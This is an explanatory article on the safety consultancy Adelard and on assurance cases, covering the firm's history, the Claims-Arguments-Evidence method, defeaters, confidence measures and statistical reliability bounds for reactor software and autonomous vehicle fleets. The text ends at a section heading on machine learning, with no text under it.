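# Adelard and assurance cases for AI and autonomous systems

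## Safety cases and the history of Adelard

Adelard is a London consultancy that works on the safety and dependability of computer-based systems, including reactor protection, air traffic management, military equipment and, since about 2021, high-rise housing. Robin Bloomfield and Peter Froome founded it in 1987, and NCC Group, a listed British cyber security company, bought it in April 2022. Adelard is best known for helping to turn the safety case into a structured document that a regulator can examine step by step.

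A safety case is, roughly, a written explanation of why people should believe a system is safe enough to use. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, define it as "a documented body of evidence" that makes "a convincing and valid argument" that the system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". The definition requires only adequate safety because no plant is free of risk. It specifies the application and environment because a pressure sensor with a sound safety case in a brewery may not have one on a reactor. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to explain what they are supposed to show and why they show it.

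The safety case changes as the plant develops. Early versions may record the test coverage the designers plan, and later versions the coverage they achieved. Some assumptions, such as a component's failure rate, may still be plausible guesses when the plant is ready to start. The system may then receive only conditional acceptance, and the operator has to monitor those assumptions in service.

### From rules to goals

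Safety law long consisted of specific instructions, such as fitting a guard to a machine or inspecting a boiler at set intervals. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, trace the British move away from such rules largely to two official reports. In 1972, a committee under Lord Robens reported on safety and health at work. In 1990, Lord Cullen's inquiry reported on the explosions and fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988.

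Prescriptive rules make safety look like the regulator's job, although it is legally the operator's. An operator who has carried out every mandated action has complied with the law, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on the rules and whoever wrote them. Because the rules are based on past experience, they can also be inappropriate or even create dangers in an industry where technology changes quickly, and they may stop an operator from adopting better practices than the rule-writers knew.

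Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the outcome and the operator chooses how to achieve it, but must show that the plant does so. In the British nuclear industry, the goal is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the licensee demonstrates this in the safety case. Trade was another reason for goal-based regulation, since detailed national prescriptions can act as barriers to open markets and suppliers wanted room to offer different technical solutions.

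Bloomfield and Bishop argue all this from principle and don't compare accident rates under the two kinds of regime. The cost of demonstrating safety is easier to document. Bishop and Bloomfield cite the computer-based protection system of the Darlington reactor in Canada, whose software took around 50 person-years to assess, probably more than it took to develop. The assessment also delayed the reactor's start-up, which lost many millions of dollars in income. Bishop and Bloomfield recommend building the safety case alongside the design, so that engineers can reject an option before it is built if its safety would be too expensive to justify.

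People can also disagree about how much risk reduction a goal such as ALARP requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed British nuclear regulation, reported in 2025 that the regulator had a good reputation for safety but that people in the industry found the system slow, inefficient and costly. Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, accepts some of this, including that operators are reluctant to push back. He also gives an example of the system working, in which a design was not accepted because it let a less critical system modify the behaviour of a more critical one. The United States has kept a more compliance-based approach, and Bishop thinks one country is unlikely to recognise another's licensing decisions soon.

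### Sizewell B and the founders

Adelard grew out of the project to build Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, which was to be Britain's first pressurised water reactor. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the nationalised power company, proposed to use software in the reactor's primary protection system, which monitors the plant's measurements and shuts the reactor down when they leave safe limits. Engineers usually guard against failure with several redundant channels, but if every channel runs the same program, a single software fault can make them all fail at once.

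Bloomfield was then working at the CEGB on how to assess this software. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recounts that he and Froome wrote specifications for the protection systems of research reactors in VDM, a mathematical language for describing what a program must do. Cliff Jones, one of VDM's creators at IBM's Vienna laboratory, helped them. A proof can show that a program satisfies its specification, but Jones insisted that no proof can show that the specification describes anything useful. The structured safety case developed out of the resulting need to combine proofs with tests and engineering judgement. Bloomfield and Froome founded Adelard to apply these ideas, and Jones sat on its early advisory board.

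Other accounts name Peter Bishop, long the firm's chief scientist, as a founder. The evidence favours Froome. Bloomfield is a first-hand witness, and Bishop's staff profile at City, University of London lists him as chief scientist, not founder. It also lists his former employers as the CEGB and National Power, which the government created when it broke up the CEGB around 1990, about three years after Adelard opened. Bishop probably joined later. The confusion is understandable because he worked extensively on assessing the Sizewell B protection software, and Bloomfield and Bishop trace the firm's safety-case work to all three men's involvement at the time of the Sizewell inquiry.

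Bishop and Bloomfield also share a chair in system and software dependability at the same university, now City St George's, University of London. Bloomfield was appointed there in 2000 and headed its Centre for Software Reliability from 2003 to 2011, while spending most of his working time at Adelard. Bishop joined the university in 2001. Much of the theory credited to Adelard therefore comes from papers written with university colleagues who never worked for the firm, and the firm's work cannot always be clearly separated from the university's.

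### The manual and the standards

The safety-case ideas were first written down in SHIP, an EU-funded project on major industrial hazards, which Bishop and Bloomfield described at a conference in 1995. A British nuclear research programme then developed them further in a project called QUARC. In 1998 Adelard published the result as the Adelard Safety Case Development Manual (ASCAD), which brought the definition quoted above into general use.

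ASCAD drew heavily on nuclear experience. Its ideas about how to structure arguments came partly from safety cases for reactor pressure vessels, and it also covered worst-case bounds on reliability and how to maintain a case over a plant's life. The underlying scheme resembles one that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958, in which a "warrant" explains why the evidence supports the claim, though the Adelard engineers developed theirs somewhat independently. In 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop still called ASCAD the only manual of its kind. That claim is slightly doubtful, because their reference list includes a 2006 *Safety Case Development Manual* from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

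In 1989 the Ministry of Defence issued a draft standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55, after finding defects in some operational systems. The draft centred on mathematical verification and statistical testing, and industry pressed for changes. The full standard, issued in 1997, was the first in the world to explicitly require a software safety case, and Adelard drafted those requirements. They gave suppliers more freedom in how to justify their software, but the standard still ranked direct evidence above indirect, quantitative above qualitative, and deterministic evidence, such as a proof, above statistical.

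The ministry later merged 00-55 into a companion standard, Def Stan 00-56. The 2004 issue of 00-56 defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", whereas ASCAD had put the evidence first. Putting the argument first helps prevent long safety cases that nobody can follow, which are a common problem.

Adelard also had influence outside defence, but its share is harder to determine. The Civil Aviation Authority drafted goal-based rules for air traffic software in 1998, and the licensing requirements used to assess new British reactor designs distinguish claims, arguments and evidence, which are Adelard's own terms. ISO/IEC 15026, the international standard on assurance cases, which cover security and reliability as well as safety, also uses these terms. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence than the drafting of 00-55. Bloomfield and Bishop credit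 the US Department of Homeland Security with sponsoring the draft of ISO/IEC 15026, though they print its number as 50126, apparently by mistake. IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of programmable electronics, did not require a safety case when Bloomfield and Bishop wrote.

Work on safety arguments was also under way at the University of York, where John McDermid's research led to the Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly set out in his 1998 doctoral thesis. It presents an argument as a diagram of goals and the support for them. By 2010 it was the dominant notation in British defence. Adelard's own notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), left more of the reasoning to written narrative.

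### A smart sensor in a nuclear plant

Much of the firm's nuclear business concerns equipment far simpler than a reactor protection system. One example is the pressure transmitter, which reports the pressure in a pipe. A modern one contains a microprocessor and software, and the nuclear operator buys it off the shelf from a manufacturer that designed it for industrial customers. The industry calls this a smart device. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, a paper on commercial off-the-shelf embedded digital devices, gives radiation monitors, uninterruptible power supplies and temperature sensors as other examples. The user can set an alarm threshold or a measuring range but cannot reprogram the device to do something else.

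If the transmitter reads low at the wrong moment, the plant may fail to react, and several identical transmitters with the same software fault may all read low together. The operator needs grounds for trusting software it did not write. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, sets out these grounds in its principle ESS.27. *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) describes the required justification as "multi-legged", meaning that separate lines of argument, based on different evidence, support the same claim.

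The production excellence leg covers how the manufacturer made the device, from the initial specification to the finished, installed system. An assessor looks for software development that follows accepted standards, a modern quality management system, and a test programme that checks every function. For the independent confidence building leg, people independent of the manufacturer assess the device itself, using techniques that differ from those used in production. They may analyse the source code without running it, or run many randomly chosen tests that resemble real use. Commissioning tests and records of earlier service can also count. How much of this the transmitter needs depends on the safety class of its job in the plant.

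The British nuclear industry assesses production excellence with Emphasis, which compares a manufacturer's development process with IEC 61508. According to Adelard's *Assessment of software development*, the firm helped devise Emphasis, develops and maintains its software tool, and assesses manufacturers on behalf of nuclear licensees. Adelard also produced the first Emphasis assessment at safety integrity level 2, on a scale of 1 to 4. It calls itself the leading independent company in the field. Adelard therefore both maintains the tool and sells assessments that use it, but the licensee remains answerable to ONR for the result.

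A manufacturer that never expected a nuclear assessor may well fall short, but that need not rule the transmitter out. If the manufacturer has no record of its developers' competence, the licensee can review their CVs. If tests of individual software modules are missing, the manufacturer can carry them out late. Either party can also add statistical tests. These compensating measures repair the production case, but the licensee still has to provide independent confidence building.

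Inspecting a supplier's paperwork is in some tension with Bloomfield and Bishop's slogan for safety cases, "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried", because it looks much like measuring effort. *Safety Justification Frameworks* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) addresses this by giving process evidence a supporting role. Good process does not show directly that a device behaves correctly, but it gives reason to believe that the manufacturer performed the tests properly, recorded them, and ran them on the right version. That seems a fair defence, and it also explains why even excellent process could never be enough alone.

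The extra leg reduces doubt by less than simple multiplication would suggest. Suppose each leg on its own would leave an assessor with 10% doubt that the transmitter meets its target. If the legs failed independently, both together would leave 1%. Work that Bloomfield and Bishop summarise, much of it by Bev Littlewood and David Wright of City, shows that a second leg helps but that the assessor cannot expect to reach 1%. The legs can share a weakness. If the written specification misstates how the transmitter should respond to a sudden pressure drop, the manufacturer may build faithfully to the wrong description and the independent testers may check against it too.

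The right balance between the legs is still an open question. Bishop reported in September 2025 that Adelard was leading research on it for CINIF, a forum of British nuclear operators and regulators, along with a project on lighter assessment for simple devices such as pressure sensors and flowmeters. The latest issue of the regulator's guide, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), contains no technical changes, and the guide is due for major review in December 2026.

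### The sale to NCC Group and after

NCC Group acquired Adelard on 21 April 2022, according to its *Acquisition of Adelard LLP*. The 2019 date given in some accounts cannot be right, because *Use and licensing of COTS digital devices in safety critical industries* (Guerra, Butler and colleagues, 2019) still described Adelard as "an independent company" in October of that year.

The buyer, NCC Group (2022), reports in *Notes to the Financial Statements* that on 20 April, a day before the announced date, shareholders approved the purchase of substantially all of Adelard's assets for £3 million, subject to a working capital adjustment. Only £1.0 million of this was cash. The other £1.9 million or so depended on the transfer of Adelard's contracts to the new owner and on revenue in the following financial year.

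NCC Group said it bought Adelard to offer safety and security work together and to strengthen its position in operational technology, the computers that control physical plant, where it expected strong growth over the next ten years. Bloomfield and Bishop had already urged in 2010 that safety cases cover deliberate attacks. A safety case that covers only random failures provides little evidence about the risk from an intruder who alters the software on purpose.

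Housing has been Adelard's most visible new line of work since the sale, although it began earlier. By May 2021, Adelard was working with the landlord Clarion on a safety case programme for its higher-risk buildings. The Building Safety Act 2022, which followed the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London, then made safety cases compulsory for such buildings. Adelard's *Case Study* (2024) describes a pilot with Gentoo, a housing association in Sunderland. Landlords had tended to manage gas, asbestos, fire and structural compliance separately, so nobody saw the whole risk. Adelard's consultants supplied an outline argument in ASCE, the firm's software for writing safety cases, and Gentoo's staff adapted it to one high-rise block and attached their own surveys and policies. In a joint workshop, they then worked through what-if scenarios to identify hazards and entered them in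 a risk register. By the end, Gentoo had its first safety case report and a team able to write more. The case study is a vendor's account and does not measure whether the block became safer.

Adelard has also continued its nuclear work. According to its *News* page, the firm held a workshop in March 2024 to gather views for research, sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on a safety-case framework suited to American plants. The commission's interest is notable because it has a tradition of compliance-based regulation. Adelard has also written two reports for ONR on artificial intelligence in the nuclear industry. One of them, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), has an Adelard letterhead and an NCC Group copyright line, which indicates that the parent company still uses the name for a practice within it.

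Adelard's parent, NCC Group, now calls itself a "pure-play" cyber security business. Its *Unaudited interim results* (2026) report that it completed the sale of Escode, its other main business, on 29 May 2026. The board had also considered selling the whole company, but *Conclusion of the Cyber Strategic Review* announced on 11 June that NCC Group would stay listed and was not in talks with a buyer. Guy Ellis became chief executive on 27 October. *FY26 trading update and new CEO appointed* put annual cyber revenue at about £235 million and did not mention Adelard, a £3 million acquisition that is small by comparison. Full-year results, with more detail on strategy, are due on 10 December 2026.

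## How a Claims-Arguments-Evidence case is built and challenged

A case in Adelard's notation is a tree. The top node is a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the shutdown software is reliable enough". The bottom nodes are evidence, such as test reports, analyses and service records. The arguments in between are the reasons each claim follows from the claims or evidence beneath it.

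In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra match these parts to Toulmin's model of everyday reasoning. Evidence is what Toulmin called grounds. An argument combines his warrant, the general rule that leads from the facts to the conclusion, with his backing, the reasons for trusting that rule. For example, the evidence that a pressure vessel will hold in service might be that it held one and a half times its working pressure in a test. The warrant is that vessels that survive such a test rarely fail at lower pressure, and the backing is the engineering science behind that rule.

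### One claim from top to bottom

In the original CAE, an argument could take any form, which left authors with too much choice. In 2014 Bloomfield and his colleague Kate Netkachova reduced the choice to five kinds of step, called building blocks. Most blocks have a side-claim, an extra condition that must hold for the step to work. The reactor example below uses invented figures and extends an example on statistical testing in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California.

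"Reliable enough" is too vague to test, so the author starts with a **concretion** block, which replaces the claim with a precise one. The new claim is that a named version of the software, on a named reactor, has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 1 in 1,000. The side-claim is that this figure is what "reliable enough" means here, for instance because the plant's overall safety analysis assumes it.

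A **calculation** block derives the number in the parent claim from numbers in the subclaims. Suppose 80% of the demands on the software come from slow rises in temperature and 20% from sudden losses of pressure. If the pfd is 0.0005 for slow rises and 0.002 for sudden losses, the overall pfd is 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0008, which is within the target. The side-claim is that the formula applies, meaning that the two kinds of demand cover every case without overlapping and the 80:20 split is right.

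A **substitution** block lets the author support a claim about one property, or one description of the system, with a claim about another. Engineers can't observe a pfd directly, so here they use statistical theory to infer it, at a stated level of confidence, from a long run of failure-free tests, several thousand for targets like these. The side-claim is that the theory is valid and that the engineers have applied it properly, which includes drawing the tests at random from the demands the plant will really produce.

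An **evidence incorporation** block connects the test report to a claim about what the tests measured. The claim must be that the software handled 5,000 successive demands without a failure, and that there were no other failures. Saying only that it "passed 5,000 tests" is not enough, because Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures. The block's side-claim is that the report can be trusted.

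That side-claim needs support too, and the author can split it up with a **decomposition** block, which divides a claim over a list of parts, hazards or periods of time. Here the subclaims are that the testers followed a sound procedure, that they tested the software that will run in the reactor, and that the test oracle, which judges each result right or wrong, is sound. The decomposition has its own side-claim, which is that the list is complete, so nothing else could have invalidated the tests. In a decomposition over hazards, the side-claim would be that the analysts have found every hazard and considered them both individually and in combination.

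Bloomfield and Rushby call the statement about 5,000 demands the measured claim, because it describes the evidence, and the statement about the pfd the useful claim, because it interprets the evidence. Confusing the two can lead to bad decisions. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of American warplanes in the Second World War, which came back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The count covered only planes that had returned, so it showed where a plane could be hit and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the areas with fewer holes, although the count had seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage.

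### What Assurance 2.0 adds

In many older cases, the subclaims only made the parent claim likely. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for deductive steps, in which the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are:

(side-claim and all subclaims) ⇒ parent claim

Their reason is that a step which merely suggests its conclusion leaves a doubt unstated. Without its side-claim, the decomposition above could have three true subclaims and still fail to support its conclusion, perhaps because someone mixed up the result files. To make the step deductive, the author has to write "nothing else could have spoiled the tests", which a reviewer can then challenge. The step is still not a mathematical proof, because its premises are plausible rather than certain. If the author can't make a step deductive, they have to mark the gap.

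A case would become unreadable if it also had to justify the statistics of random testing from scratch. Bloomfield and Rushby put such material in theories, which are separate accounts of a method, reviewed by specialists and reusable in other cases. The author of the reactor case then only has to show that the theory fits the reactor. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) even recommends that standards bodies publish theories instead of guidelines.

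Reviewers have always raised doubts about cases, but Assurance 2.0 includes each doubt in the diagram as a defeater, with its own subcase of argument and evidence. A defeater in the reactor case might be that the engineers checked the oracle only against the previous version of the software. If the doubt is justified, they must change the case or the system. If it isn't, they can keep the refutation on file for later reviewers who raise the same doubt. Until they settle it, the claim above it in the diagram counts as unsupported but not as false, since a bad oracle does not show that the software is unreliable.

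A separate team can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is unsafe or that the case fails. A counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

The work is finished when confidence in the top claim is indefeasible, meaning that the developers have dealt with every doubt they know of and are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them.

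### Assessing the finished case

Bloomfield and Rushby assess a case in four ways: logically, probabilistically, dialectically and for residual risk. The logical assessment matters most. Software can check whether the case is valid, meaning that the tree is connected, every branch ends properly and no defeater is still open. People have to judge whether it is sound, meaning that each step is justified and the evidence is strong enough.

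A claim can be very probable after the evidence comes in simply because it was very probable before. To judge what the evidence itself contributes, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures. One is due to the economist John Maynard Keynes and another to the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing during wartime codebreaking. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, they are:

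Keynes = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Good = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(C | E) is its probability afterwards. Keynes's measure shows how far the evidence has raised belief in the claim. Good's measure shows how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Zero means the evidence is irrelevant.

Suppose an expert starts neutral on whether the test oracle is sound, so P(C) = 0.5. The oracle then passes a trial that the expert thinks a sound oracle would pass 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. The chance of a pass was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the probability that the oracle is sound rises to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. In base-10 logarithms, Keynes's measure is log(0.75 / 0.5), or about 0.18, and Good's is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 0.48. If the expert had started at 0.9, Keynes's measure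 would have been only 0.03, while Good's would not have changed.

The inputs are subjective. Experts may set a pointer on a coloured scale, or choose words such as "confident" and "surprised", which the assessor converts to 0.9 and 0.1. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that an expert who moves from neutral (0.5) to confident gives a Keynes measure of 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". That seems harsh, because a claim that starts at 0.5 cannot score above 0.30 on this measure, however strong the evidence. A threshold for Keynes's measure means little unless the assessor knows the starting probability.

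Psychologists have found that people handle probabilities badly. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people are naturally judging how well the description supports each statement, which is what confirmation measures capture. This is only partly reassuring, because the formulas need probabilities as inputs, and an expert who judges support when asked for a probability will supply the wrong number. Asking for the same quantity in two ways can expose some inconsistencies, because log [ P(E | C) / P(E) ] should equal Keynes's measure.

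Bloomfield and Rushby do not insist on numbers and advise against making a numerical score a rigid criterion. Asking the questions can be enough, without calculating anything. If the engineers tried the oracle only on an older version of the software and the requirements have since changed, the good result may be about as likely with an unsound oracle as with a sound one, in which case it is almost no evidence that the oracle is sound.

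For the probabilistic assessment, experts estimate how likely each claim at the bottom of a sound case is to be true, and software combines the estimates level by level up to the top claim. It can multiply them or, more cautiously, add up the doubts. Three subclaims and a side-claim at 99% each give about 96% either way. But if every claim rests on four others through four levels, there are 256 claims at the bottom. Multiplication then leaves less than 8% confidence in the top claim, and adding the doubts leaves none. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute figures mean little. They use the figures to compare parts of a case and to decide where a less critical system can manage with cheaper evidence. When the top claim has to include a number, such as a probability of failure on demand, they state the number in the claim and justify it in the argument.

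The dialectical assessment examines the search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge this search as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method and the care taken. Counting defeaters is a poor test because authors can inflate the total with trivial variations.

For each residual doubt, the developers consider how likely they are to be wrong in accepting it and how bad the worst result would be. They have to resolve any doubt above the threshold for concern. Smaller doubts can add up. For example, if an automatic code checker leaves questions for a human to settle, ten such judgements might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

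### ASCE and automatic checking

In ASCE, authors can draw these trees in CAE or the Goal Structuring Notation and link each part of the diagram to outside documents and tools. A prototype extension can check validity, colour weak claims, and assemble parts of a case from a library of theories. It was developed in CLARISSA, a project led by Honeywell with Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas, and funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

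A well-formed assurance case diagram can still contain contradictions. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that a student called Tim is a safe driver. One claim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial to his good driving might mention a minor one. A program that checks only whether the boxes in the diagram connect would miss this contradiction.

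CLARISSA translates the statements in a case into logic. The author records an object, a property and an environment for each statement, for example that the ArduCopter drone software is "fit for purpose" in its "intended environment". A language model can suggest these entries, though its help was still limited in 2024. ASCE turns the whole case into a logic program, and a reasoning engine called s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim. If it fails, the engine can show what is missing or which defeater is still open. Authors can also write rules, for example that nothing may be both safe and hazardous, or that every assessment must be complete. In the drone example, such a rule identified a security assessment that nobody had recorded as complete.

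The engine finds only the kinds of conflict that someone has written a rule for, and it cannot check whether a test report is true. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who tried the method on avionics and nuclear cases, but they don't count the flaws it found or the hours it saved.

Bloomfield has doubts about handing more of the work to AI. In a talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) described using Google's Gemini Pro to turn 285 real safety-case claims into simple logical statements. The meaning changed or disappeared in 36 of them, about 13%. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". Translating the logic back into English exposed many of the losses but could miss an error made at the first step.

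Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the Hardens project, which built a demonstration reactor shutdown system. Their lists overlapped on the main risks, and each added something. Both found the general class of the defeater he considered most important, but neither included the defeater itself. These were the models of early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. He also found generating defeaters "somewhat addictive", but his main worry is that a fluent draft can displace engineers' own thinking. They learn how a system can fail by struggling to write the case, so the worry applies however accurate the models are.

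### Criticisms and current practice

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for this reason. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review of 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. He still recommended making safety cases better and shorter rather than abolishing them.

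Bloomfield and Rushby answer this objection with defeaters and counter-cases. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) offers some evidence on how these work in practice, from interviews with 19 people who had experience of real cases. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and averaged 16 years in assurance work, and 13 were from North America. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers, and 12 had used defeaters. One recalled that their organisation found about 25 problems its earlier safety cases had missed when it first used defeaters, and that around 12 of these were hard to fix.

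That is one person's recollection, but it suggests that defeaters can uncover real faults. They don't remove the bias, since a team that is sure of its aircraft can write weak defeaters and refute them all. Participants also complained that they did not know when to stop looking. Indefeasibility is supposed to be the stopping point, but the people who judge that "no credible doubts remain" may be overconfident. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found in *Defeater Cards* that teams still handle defeaters in an ad hoc way and document them poorly, and proposed a standard form for recording them.

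Methods for calculating numerical confidence in a case have fared worse. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods and got implausible results from every one by slightly altering the inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods failed because they used probability to judge both whether the argument was sound and how strong it was. Assurance 2.0 separates the two judgments. This diagnosis is reasonable, but in 2024 they had yet to try their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples, though they intended to. Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Only two had used such a method on a real system.

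It is also hard to show that safety cases improve safety. Companies keep most real cases confidential, so researchers mainly study the opinions of the people who write them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the impressive safety record of commercial aircraft, but that industry has mostly certified its software against a detailed standard. Diemert and colleagues answer that cases are especially useful for novel systems, where established methods fit badly. That is plausible, but they haven't measured it. Of the 19 people they interviewed, 17 said that assessing confidence in a case had helped their projects, but only six described using the results to support a decision to deploy a system.

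## Evidence for autonomous vehicles and machine learning

A system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. If the system fails occasionally, engineers can estimate its pfd by dividing the number of failures by the number of demands. But a protection system or self-driving car that is nearly good enough to use will probably pass every test, so this method would give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. Engineers then have to work out how much a run of tests without failure proves.

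### Counting tests

If a system's pfd is p and the demands are independent, the chance that it survives n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need a run so long that a system exactly at that limit would have only a 1% chance of completing it. Writing a for that 1%:

(1 − p)^n = a, so n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.0001 and a = 0.01, n is 46,050 demands. A target of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600, so each tenfold improvement requires about ten times as many tests.

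As in the earlier reactor case, the testers must draw the demands at random from real use and detect every failure. The result of one demand must not affect the next, and the system must stay the same throughout testing. If the developers change the software after test 40,000, strictly speaking, they have to start again.

The protection software at Sizewell B shows how hard it can be to demonstrate that software meets even a modest reliability target. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that the original requirement was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators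 accepted that figure based on the production process and analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it only after the reactor was licensed.

### Two conservative bounds

An assessor who is 99% confident still has 1% doubt, and somebody has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the assessor has doubt x that the pfd is below y. In the worst case that fits this belief, the pfd is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

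(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With 1% doubt about a pfd of 1 in 2,000, this gives 0.01 + 0.0005 − 0.000005 = 0.010495, or about 1 in 95. Almost all of that comes from the doubt. An assessor starting from a claim of 1 in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident in it to support a figure of 1 in 1,000. Strigini (2025), Bishop's colleague at City, makes the same point by combining a 90% belief that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million with a 10% belief that it is 1 in 100, which gives an overall chance of about 1 in 1,000.

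Bishop and colleagues accept that the bound is too pessimistic to be useful on its own. It improves quickly with testing, because a system that always fails can't pass even one test. In the first example, 50 failure-free demands lower the bound from 0.010495 to 0.000573. More tests cannot lower it below the original y of 0.0005 unless the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults.

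Bishop and Bloomfield had derived another bound in the 1990s, for software that engineers repair as they go. Suppose it starts with N faults, and the engineers remove each one the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour is still present after T hours with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λT). Faults with a high λ have probably gone by then, and faults with a low λ rarely cause trouble. The worst is in between, where the derivative e^(−λT)(1 − λT) is zero, at λ = 1/T. That fault contributes 1/(eT), so

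failure rate after T hours ≤ N/(eT)

With ten faults and 100,000 hours of use, the failure rate is at most 0.000037 per hour, or one failure every 27,000 hours. The bound depends on an estimate of N, a steady pattern of use, and repairs that always work and never add a new fault. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how serious each fault is.

### From a test fleet to the public road

Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe. That is 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 25 miles an hour, according to Strigini (2021). Earlier evidence can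 shorten the test. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target, 69 million miles are enough, though that much confidence seems hard to justify before the car has driven on the road.

Bishop and colleagues therefore ask a smaller question, which is how likely the fleet is to get through a limited further period without a mishap. The assessor supplies only a probability P that the vehicle has no dangerous design fault. Let u be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have survived the running so far, and let the future period be k times as long as the past one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of no mishap in that period is

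[P + (1 − P)u^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)u]

Nobody knows u, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer. As with the repaired software, this is an intermediate value, because a very dangerous vehicle would have crashed already and a slightly dangerous one will probably continue to run safely. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the lowest answer is about 0.94. With P = 0.92, it is 0.95, so a mine that has run a fixed fleet of autonomous trucks safely for one year can be 95% confident that the next five years will also be safe.

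This confidence lasts for less time if the fleet grows. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total running time grows with the square of calendar time, and one safe year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years of operation. In another example, an operator runs five vehicles safely for two years, which supports ten more years with the same five. If the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the supported period drops to about 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. A company or regulator could use this calculation to decide how fast a fleet may grow.

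For cars on public roads, the method works only in the early stages. Few people would be highly confident that such complex software has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest using a very low accident rate instead of zero, which makes little difference over a short period. In their example, an assessor has 80% confidence in such a rate and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap during testing. One test car runs for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After that, the 13 car-months of safe running support 39 more, or just over four months for the nine cars.

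A single mishap invalidates the argument. That seems right for a car with very few miles, but even an acceptably safe model will eventually have accidents, and the method doesn't cover that stage. Future driving conditions also have to resemble past ones, so a summer of testing gives little support for driving on ice. Software updates are a more constant problem because manufacturers change their cars frequently. Safe miles from the old version still count if the new one is at least as safe, but someone has to show that it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes continuing research on that argument.

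### What machine learning changes

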